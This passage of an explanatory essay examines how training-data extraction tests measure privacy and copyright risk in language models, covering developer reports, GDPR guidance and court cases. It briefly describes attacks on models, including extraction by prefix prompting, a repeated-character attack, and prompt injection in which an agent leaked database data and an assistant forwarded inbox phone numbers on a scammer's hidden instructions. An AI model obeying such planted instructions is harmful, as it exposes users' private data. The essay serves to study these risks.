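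Kouam and colleagues then tested whether strongly memorised routes were easier to recover. In one test, the attacker knew where someone had been for the first 6, 12 or 24 hours and tried to recover the rest of the three days. In another, the attacker knew the person's home and tried to find their workplace. In Shanghai, routes that the model had memorised more strongly were generally easier to recover. The relationship was weaker in the other two cities, and it almost disappeared in some of the tests that started from a person's home.

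Yet Shanghai had the weakest memorisation of the three. 22% of its routes ranked in the most probable tenth of their comparison groups, compared with 67% in Shenzhen and 89% in the Japanese city. A developer can't rely on a high memorisation score to pick out the people whose movements a stranger could reconstruct.

### Who would have the preceding text

The identifier test in *Leak It* assumes an attacker who has the text before an address but not the address itself. Few people are in that position, because the two normally appear in the same document. A colleague copied on Colin's email would know about the clinic and the lift, but would also have his number. A relative might know about his clinic appointment, but not the email's wording.

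The test becomes realistic when an attacker has the beginning of a document but not the rest. Someone may have blacked out the sensitive part, or the attacker may have stolen only some pages of a medical file.

Suppose a clinic trains a model on its letters to doctors, and the company that supplies the software later sells the model to insurers. A clerk at Colin's insurer has a letter about him in which the clinic has blacked out the diagnosis. The clerk gives the model the letter up to that point and draws 32 samples, 24 of which contain "epilepsy". The clerk then changes the name and date of birth and tries again. Only two samples now contain "epilepsy", which suggests that the model links the diagnosis to Colin rather than inferring it from the rest of the letter.

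A prefix test of this letter would closely imitate the attack. The clerk has the true prefix, as the evaluator would, and can recognise the probable answer without knowing it in advance. The insurer could also use the diagnosis to raise Colin's premium.

For the email to Ruth, however, only Colin, Ruth and anyone else who has the email could prompt the model as the evaluator does, and they all have the number already. A successful test is still a good reason for the developer to investigate.

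Most of the 83 leaks in *Leak It* are probably more like the email than the letter. The Pile is public, so anyone who found the text before an address there could have read the address too. The experiment is good evidence that models can reproduce personal details, which is a warning to anyone training on private documents, but it provides little evidence that 83 people were at risk of harm.

### What a partial medical record reveals

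Medical records offer a more realistic test, because someone may well know part of a patient's history. Tonekaboni and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew and looked for patients for whom more than 30% of the model's continuations contained a sensitive diagnosis. They found none when they gave the model only basic details such as age and sex. When they gave it the first 50 codes of each record, it predicted a mental health condition for 202 patients, and the prediction was correct for 72% of them.

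A model can make a correct prediction without leaking training data. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient whose count of a type of immune cell was very low, as is common in people with HIV. A doctor might have suspected the same. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more concerned about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. They saw no clear reason in the prompt and marked the case for further checks. Falls could be a weak sign of heavy drinking, so this case is not clear evidence of memorisation either.

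A comparison with patients outside the training data helps to settle such questions. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the records of 228,508 hospital patients. They tested it on 300 of these patients and 300 outside the training data, all diagnosed with depression. Each prompt was the shortest beginning of a patient's record that no other patient in the training data shared, and it did not mention depression.

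At the stage of training when the model predicted new records best, it produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for patients it had trained on and 16.8% for other patients. Being in the training data made no measurable difference. If Stibbe and colleagues had tested only the training patients, they might have counted nearly 1,000 of 6,000 continuations as leaks.

The test could still have missed some memorisation, because the prompts were deliberately short and a diagnosis might come later in the record than the model was allowed to write. When Stibbe and colleagues planted random labels in the training records of a second model, it memorised them slightly. But someone holding a fragment of one of these patients' records would have learned no more from this attack about whether the patient had depression than if the patient had never been in the training data.

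### When the detail was already public

Some of what a model reproduces is already publicly available. Whether reproducing it does further harm depends partly on who receives it and why. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which the appropriateness of sharing information depends on the sender, the subject, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared.

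Colin emailed Ruth his number so that she could reach him. If a model gives the number to his former partner, the information is the same but the recipient and the terms have changed. This is true even if somebody has since put the email in a public dataset. Enron's employees, for instance, wrote many of their emails for colleagues, not for the researchers and strangers who can now download them.

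If Colin's employer lists the number on a web page that is easy to find, the model adds little risk. But if Colin has the page taken down because his former partner keeps calling, the model may still output the number. The developer can't take back any copies of the model that people have downloaded.

Public information can also be very hard to find. Mireshghallah and Li give an example in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in the code of a web page. Pets' names are often the answers to security questions for recovering passwords, so the name could help someone break into an account. The tool found it by searching the web, so an extraction test of the model would not have revealed the problem.

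### Leaks that extraction tests do not register

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have concentrated too much on memorised training data. As their subtitle puts it, "Privacy is not just memorization!" They describe several other ways in which people lose control of their information:

- **Inference.** A model can work out where people live or what they do for a living from ordinary writing that never states it. In April 2025, people uploaded photos of dimly lit bars and random street corners to ChatGPT, which often identified the location.
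- **Chat logs.** In January 2025, security researchers found an unprotected database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats. In another case, more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became searchable online after users pressed a button to share them.
- **Retrieval and agents.** A model that can read documents and use other software may pass on what it reads. In one case, a malicious user tricked a coding agent into reading private data from a company's database and copying it into a support ticket.

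An extraction test might find nothing in any of these cases. Suppose a developer never trained its model on Colin's email, but Ruth lets an AI assistant built on the model read her inbox. A scammer sends her a message with hidden instructions to forward every phone number in the inbox, and the assistant does so. The scammer now has Colin's number, although the model never memorised it.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Beyond Data Privacy*. They distinguish leaks of training data from leaks in the systems that companies build around models, and from the use of models to profile or deceive people. Methods designed to protect training data may do little about the other two problems.

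To support their claim about research priorities, Mireshghallah and Li had a language model sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. It assigned 48.4% to leaks of training data and 43.6% to leaks of chats through the companies that run the models. Only 8% dealt with inference, agents or the gathering of scattered public information.

These figures measure what researchers study, not where people are harmed. The training data category also includes work on membership inference, differential privacy and the theft of models, so extraction accounts for only part of the 48.4%. The incidents are stronger evidence for the objection because they exposed real people's conversations.

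Mireshghallah and Li also call the reproduction of pretraining data "overrated" as a threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. The leaks in *Leak It* are some evidence against the general claim, since they came from Pythia's pretraining data. But Maricato does not report how often each address or number appeared, so we can't learn much from them about rare text. Mireshghallah and Li take fine-tuning more seriously, citing research in which it raised memorisation from at most 5% to between 60% and 75%.

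Bun and colleagues don't count a prediction as a privacy violation if it would have been the same without the person's data. That standard is sensible for deciding whether training on Colin's data exposed him. It is less useful to Colin if a stranger has worked out his address from a photo, because he is in the same danger whether or not the model trained on anything he wrote.

The best reply to the objection is that a test can be valid for one risk without covering every other. An extraction test measures whether a model will recite what it has memorised, not whether an assistant will keep Ruth's inbox private. The model could still recite memorised data even if her inbox were secure. Memorisation also deserves its own test because it is hard to undo. Removing Colin's number from a model may require retraining it, whereas a company can close an open database in minutes.

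This reply works only if people treat a low extraction rate as a result about memorised text and not as proof that a product is private. It also doesn't answer the complaint about priorities, because a valid test can still take up too much of researchers' time.

The risks are less separate than the objection suggests, because companies can train later models on users' chats. Mireshghallah and Li report that by September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were using at least some consumers' conversations for training unless those users opted out. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and relationships. A company that trains a model on those conversations needs an extraction test to find out whether the model will repeat them to somebody else.

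## How developers, regulators and courts use the results

Developers publish extraction rates mainly to show that a new model memorises less than earlier ones. Regulators and courts want to know whether a model contains personal data or a copy of a book, and a prefix test can only partly establish this.

### What developers publish

Google includes a prefix test in many of its model reports. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company tested more than 700,000 training documents with the usual 50-token prefixes and suffixes. It counted exact matches, and also counted suffixes within an edit distance of 10% as approximately memorised. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *VaultGemma* (2025) describe the same test on Google's open models.

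*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes a test in which the developers gave the model half of a training example and measured how closely its continuation resembled the rest.

| Report | Sample | Result | Conclusion in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini 2.5* | Over 700,000 documents | Much lower rate than earlier models, and no personal information in the memorised text | Any personal data is below the detection threshold |
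| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | "A large portion" of the training data | Same | Same |
| *VaultGemma* | About 1 million passages | No memorisation detected | The test bears out the benefits of differential privacy |
| *TildeOpen LLM* | Examples in each language and data type | Continuations differ from the originals on average | The model is unlikely to recite the rest of a passage |

Google's tests are good evidence that its newer models recite less text when given a true prefix and one attempt. Counting only exact matches would have made the newer models look even better, because Gemma 3 showed about 24 times as much approximate memorisation as exact memorisation. *Gemini 2.5* calls approximate memorisation less severe, but for privacy that is true only if the errors are in the secret itself.

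The conclusion in *TildeOpen LLM* is harder to support with an average. If a model recited one document in 100 and wrote something new for the other 99, the average similarity would barely change. The highest scores were for code and parallel translations, but those scores don't necessarily show memorisation. If the prompt contains a sentence in Estonian, a good model can produce the Latvian version without having seen that translation in training.

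Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives some much higher figures. Citing this report and the one on Gemma 3, Stout writes in *LLMs Are Not Databases* (2026) that recent leading models reproduce about 1% to 4% of test passages. He describes the total amount of extractable text as small compared with the training data, but it could still be large in absolute terms. If a model could reproduce 1% of a trillion tokens, that would be 10 billion tokens, or roughly the length of 70,000 novels.

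### What a result of zero shows

Google checked the memorised outputs for personal information using a tool that flags anything resembling it. The tool ignores context and produces many false alarms, so finding nothing is more reassuring than it would be with a stricter tool. But Google checked only outputs that had already passed the 50-token test. If a model gave Colin's number correctly but reworded the rest of his email, the output would fail that test and Google would not check it.

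Even a very large sample can miss a lot of extractable text. If a model reproduces none of a million random passages, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still three per million. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so up to 390,000 passages could be extractable by the same test. A random sample also contains few of the heavily repeated passages that models are most likely to memorise.

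VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is stronger evidence than its test result. The developers trained it with an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If Colin's number appeared in one sequence, an attacker with one blind guess at seven digits would have less than a one in a million chance of getting it. But the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records, and the developers included some documents up to seven times. If Colin's email were one of these, the limit would rise to about 12%. The real risk is probably far lower, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule out a risk that high. It also doesn't cover later fine-tuning, after which VaultGemma leaked many of the secrets planted by Noor and colleagues.

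Google also tried the type of attack that had worked on ChatGPT in 2023, prompting Gemini models 3,750 times with many repetitions of a single character. The Gemini 2.5 models stopped behaving normally about 59% of the time. Roughly 0.2% of the resulting outputs, or about four, matched training data, and the matches were often boilerplate. This attack recovered little with a small number of prompts, but that is much weaker evidence about attacks designed for Gemini, since the original researchers had to find a weakness specific to ChatGPT.

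### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, its developer doesn't have to treat the model itself as personal data, for instance when someone asks the developer to erase their details. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 when a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous.

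The Board rejected the idea that such models are always anonymous and told authorities to decide case by case. For a model to qualify, both of these must be very unlikely:

- someone extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- someone obtaining such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Authorities judging this must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The GDPR, which is the source of that phrase, lists cost, time and available technology among the relevant factors. The Board adds the other information a person might have and the setting in which the developer releases the model. A model that anyone can download may therefore need much more testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

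This is a more realistic standard than a worst-case test. If Ruth is the only person who could supply the prompt that makes a model produce Colin's number, a successful prefix test doesn't show that anyone else is reasonably likely to obtain the number.

Under this standard, a developer also can't establish anonymity just by pointing out that nobody has ever extracted personal data from its model. A cheap, available method counts even if no criminal has used it. The attack on ChatGPT cost about $200, which a scammer or a determined former partner could afford.

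To apply the standard, an evaluator has to count all the work an attacker would face, including picking out the right answer. A former partner who knows which area Colin moved to may be able to rule out most of the numbers a model produces, but a stranger looking for a diagnosis may have nothing to check the model's answers against. So the same generation probability could lead to different legal conclusions for different kinds of data.

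The Board expects developers to document their tests against current attacks, including regurgitation, membership inference and reconstruction. A single prefix test would cover only part of this range. In July 2025 the French privacy authority, the CNIL, published recommendations on how developers should assess whether the GDPR applies to a model. A developer that claims the GDPR doesn't apply will generally have to show that the model resists attempts to recover personal data.

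Regulators also draw on published attacks. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft expert report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, cites a study in which certain trigger words made a model emit memorised data up to 164 times as often as a neutral prompt did.

Opinion 28/2024 doesn't set a maximum extraction rate, so a developer still has to decide what counts as a leak. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), which studies requests to erase personal data, uses one alternative to the prefix test. It checks whether a model ranks a true fact about a person above 100 false alternatives, using several wordings of the same prompt. This can reveal a fact that the model would paraphrase. But it needs a control for guessing, since a model might infer someone's native language from their name.

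### Whether the law should look at the model or its output

Stout, writing for the International Center for Law and Economics, a US think tank, argues that regulators should judge privacy risk by what a model discloses in use. He says a language model encodes probabilities rather than records that someone can look up, so he rejects the comparison with a database.

Stout's argument also rests on the scope of US privacy law. Federal privacy statutes mostly apply to particular organisations and to what they do with identifiable information. The health privacy law HIPAA, for example, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a company that trains a general-purpose model on web text. California's law is broader, but Stout reads it as regulating business practices rather than a model's parameters. He also warns that treating every invented statement about a person as a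 leak would discourage useful products without protecting anyone's data.

The legal argument is stronger than some of the technical evidence for it. Stout calculates that the 2020 attack on GPT-2 succeeded for about 0.1% of outputs, but that is a minimum because the researchers checked only a small fraction of them. He also groups phone numbers with text that has few plausible continuations, although the digits of Colin's number are hard to guess.

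Stout acknowledges that standard memorisation tests mostly use ordinary text and don't directly measure whether someone could obtain sensitive personal information. This limitation weakens the case for treating low extraction rates as proof of low privacy risk, and supports his view that regulators should look beyond those rates.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue the opposite. In their view, memorisation happens during training, so the data is in the model whether or not anybody ever prompts the model to reveal it. They write about copyright and don't propose a rule for privacy, but their factual argument applies equally to Colin's number.

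The two sides disagree less about the technology than about whether a model's ability to generate its training data should matter before anyone uses that ability. Neither side claims that a model stores emails in rows like a database. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* denies in a footnote that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy, but accepts that a model can sometimes generate that data.

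Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and plans to publish the weights. Publishing them discloses the memorised records if the law treats those records as already present in the model. If the law instead requires a disclosure in the model's output, there may be nothing to act on until someone extracts a diagnosis, and by then thousands of people may have downloaded the model.

Stout's approach works better for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company can filter outputs, watch for attacks and withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, it can do none of these things reliably, so testing before release matters much more. Cooper and Grimmelmann also point out that, as well as filtering outputs, a developer can change the training data or the training method so that the model memorises less.

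### The argument over contrived prompts

Courts have heard far more about extraction in copyright cases than in privacy cases. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and showed that GPT-4, when given between a sentence and several paragraphs of an article, could continue it almost word for word for hundreds of words. According to Cooper and Grimmelmann, OpenAI called this "misuse" and "not typical or allowed user activity". The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick would also infringe copyright, since anyone could find an article in it by measuring it in exactly the right way.

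The toothpick joke fails because the person measuring the toothpick has to supply the article. Mark Lemley and Cooper make a similar point in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* about Microsoft Word, which can produce any book if somebody types it in. GPT-4, by contrast, supplied hundreds of words that were not in the prompt. The output from a contrived prompt can therefore be good evidence of what a model has memorised, provided the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

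OpenAI's objection is stronger as a claim about how people use ChatGPT. Rijo reports that the company's expert searched 20 million conversation logs and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or about one in 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts ran more than 250 million prompts, including on models that the public can't use, and extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case. Both results can be right, because the logs show what ordinary users received and the experts' prompts show more of what the models could produce.

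Searching logs would work less well for measuring privacy risk. The publishers' articles gave the experts a list of texts to look for, but nobody has a similar list of every phone number and diagnosis in the training data. A low rate can also mean many cases. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, one in 830,000 would be about 120 a day.

Courts may also receive evidence from invalid tests. Cooper says that people considering lawsuits wanted to cite a 2026 paper reporting that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 90% of some books. The paper counted matches of only five words across 100 outputs for each excerpt, and it lacked the control experiments needed to rule out chance. Carlini (2025) is worried instead that lawyers cite his papers, which are about privacy and security, as evidence both that models violate copyright and that they don't.

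### When a model contains a copy

Lemley and Cooper argue that US courts will probably decide whether a model contains a copy of a work by how easy the work is to extract. US copyright law requires a copy to be stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work from it. They compare two books that were both in Llama's training data:

- Given a short opening passage, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* book. Running the same procedure again gave the same result. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find a copy in the model.
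- The model did not reproduce Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, whatever the length of the prompt. They see no copy in any meaningful legal sense, at least on current evidence.

The hardest cases are works that take hundreds or thousands of attempts to extract. If a model produces a passage once in 1,000 attempts, Lemley and Cooper doubt that the model contains a copy, since it doesn't seem to contain the other 999 outputs either. They tentatively compare the model to a set of ingredients that becomes a copyrighted work only in the right combination. Cooper and Grimmelmann had earlier taken the broader position that a model is legally a copy of whatever it has memorised.

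Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that even a passage with a probability of one in 1,000 may be the model's most likely output, in which case beam search can find it every time. Whether a work counts as easy to extract then depends on the decoding method, so a better method could change a model's legal status even if the model stays the same.

Courts elsewhere have reached different conclusions. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, a decision that is under appeal. An English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data. According to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), the Munich court relied heavily on computer science research, while the English court relied on expert testimony.

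Lemley and Cooper note that if a model contains a copy of a copyrighted work, every download of an open model creates another copy, and a court could order the model's destruction. But the copy may still be lawful, for instance as fair use.

### Why the answer may be different for privacy

A rule based on ease of extraction makes more sense for books than for secrets. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts might ignore a copy that takes 1,000 attempts to extract, because users are unlikely to persist when they can get the book elsewhere. But Colin's former partner has no other source for the number, and so may be willing to spend all night trying to extract it.

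Length also matters differently for copyright and privacy. Copyright law can overlook the copying of a trivially small part of a work. A phone number is a tiny part of Colin's email and has no copyright protection of its own, but it is the part that could put him in danger. A model could also reveal his diagnosis in entirely new words, without copying any of the author's expression.

In other cases, copyright law is stricter than privacy law. If a model reproduces a bestselling novel, the publisher may have a strong claim even though nobody has learned anything private. A prefix test also suits the publisher's claim better than a privacy claim, because the publisher and many readers have the book and can supply its opening, while few outsiders could supply the opening of a private email.

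A privacy regulator can't adopt a copyright court's answer to whether a model "contains" a text. The court may need to know how much of the text comes out and how reliably. The regulator also needs to know whose information it is, who could realistically get it, and whether that person would recognise it.
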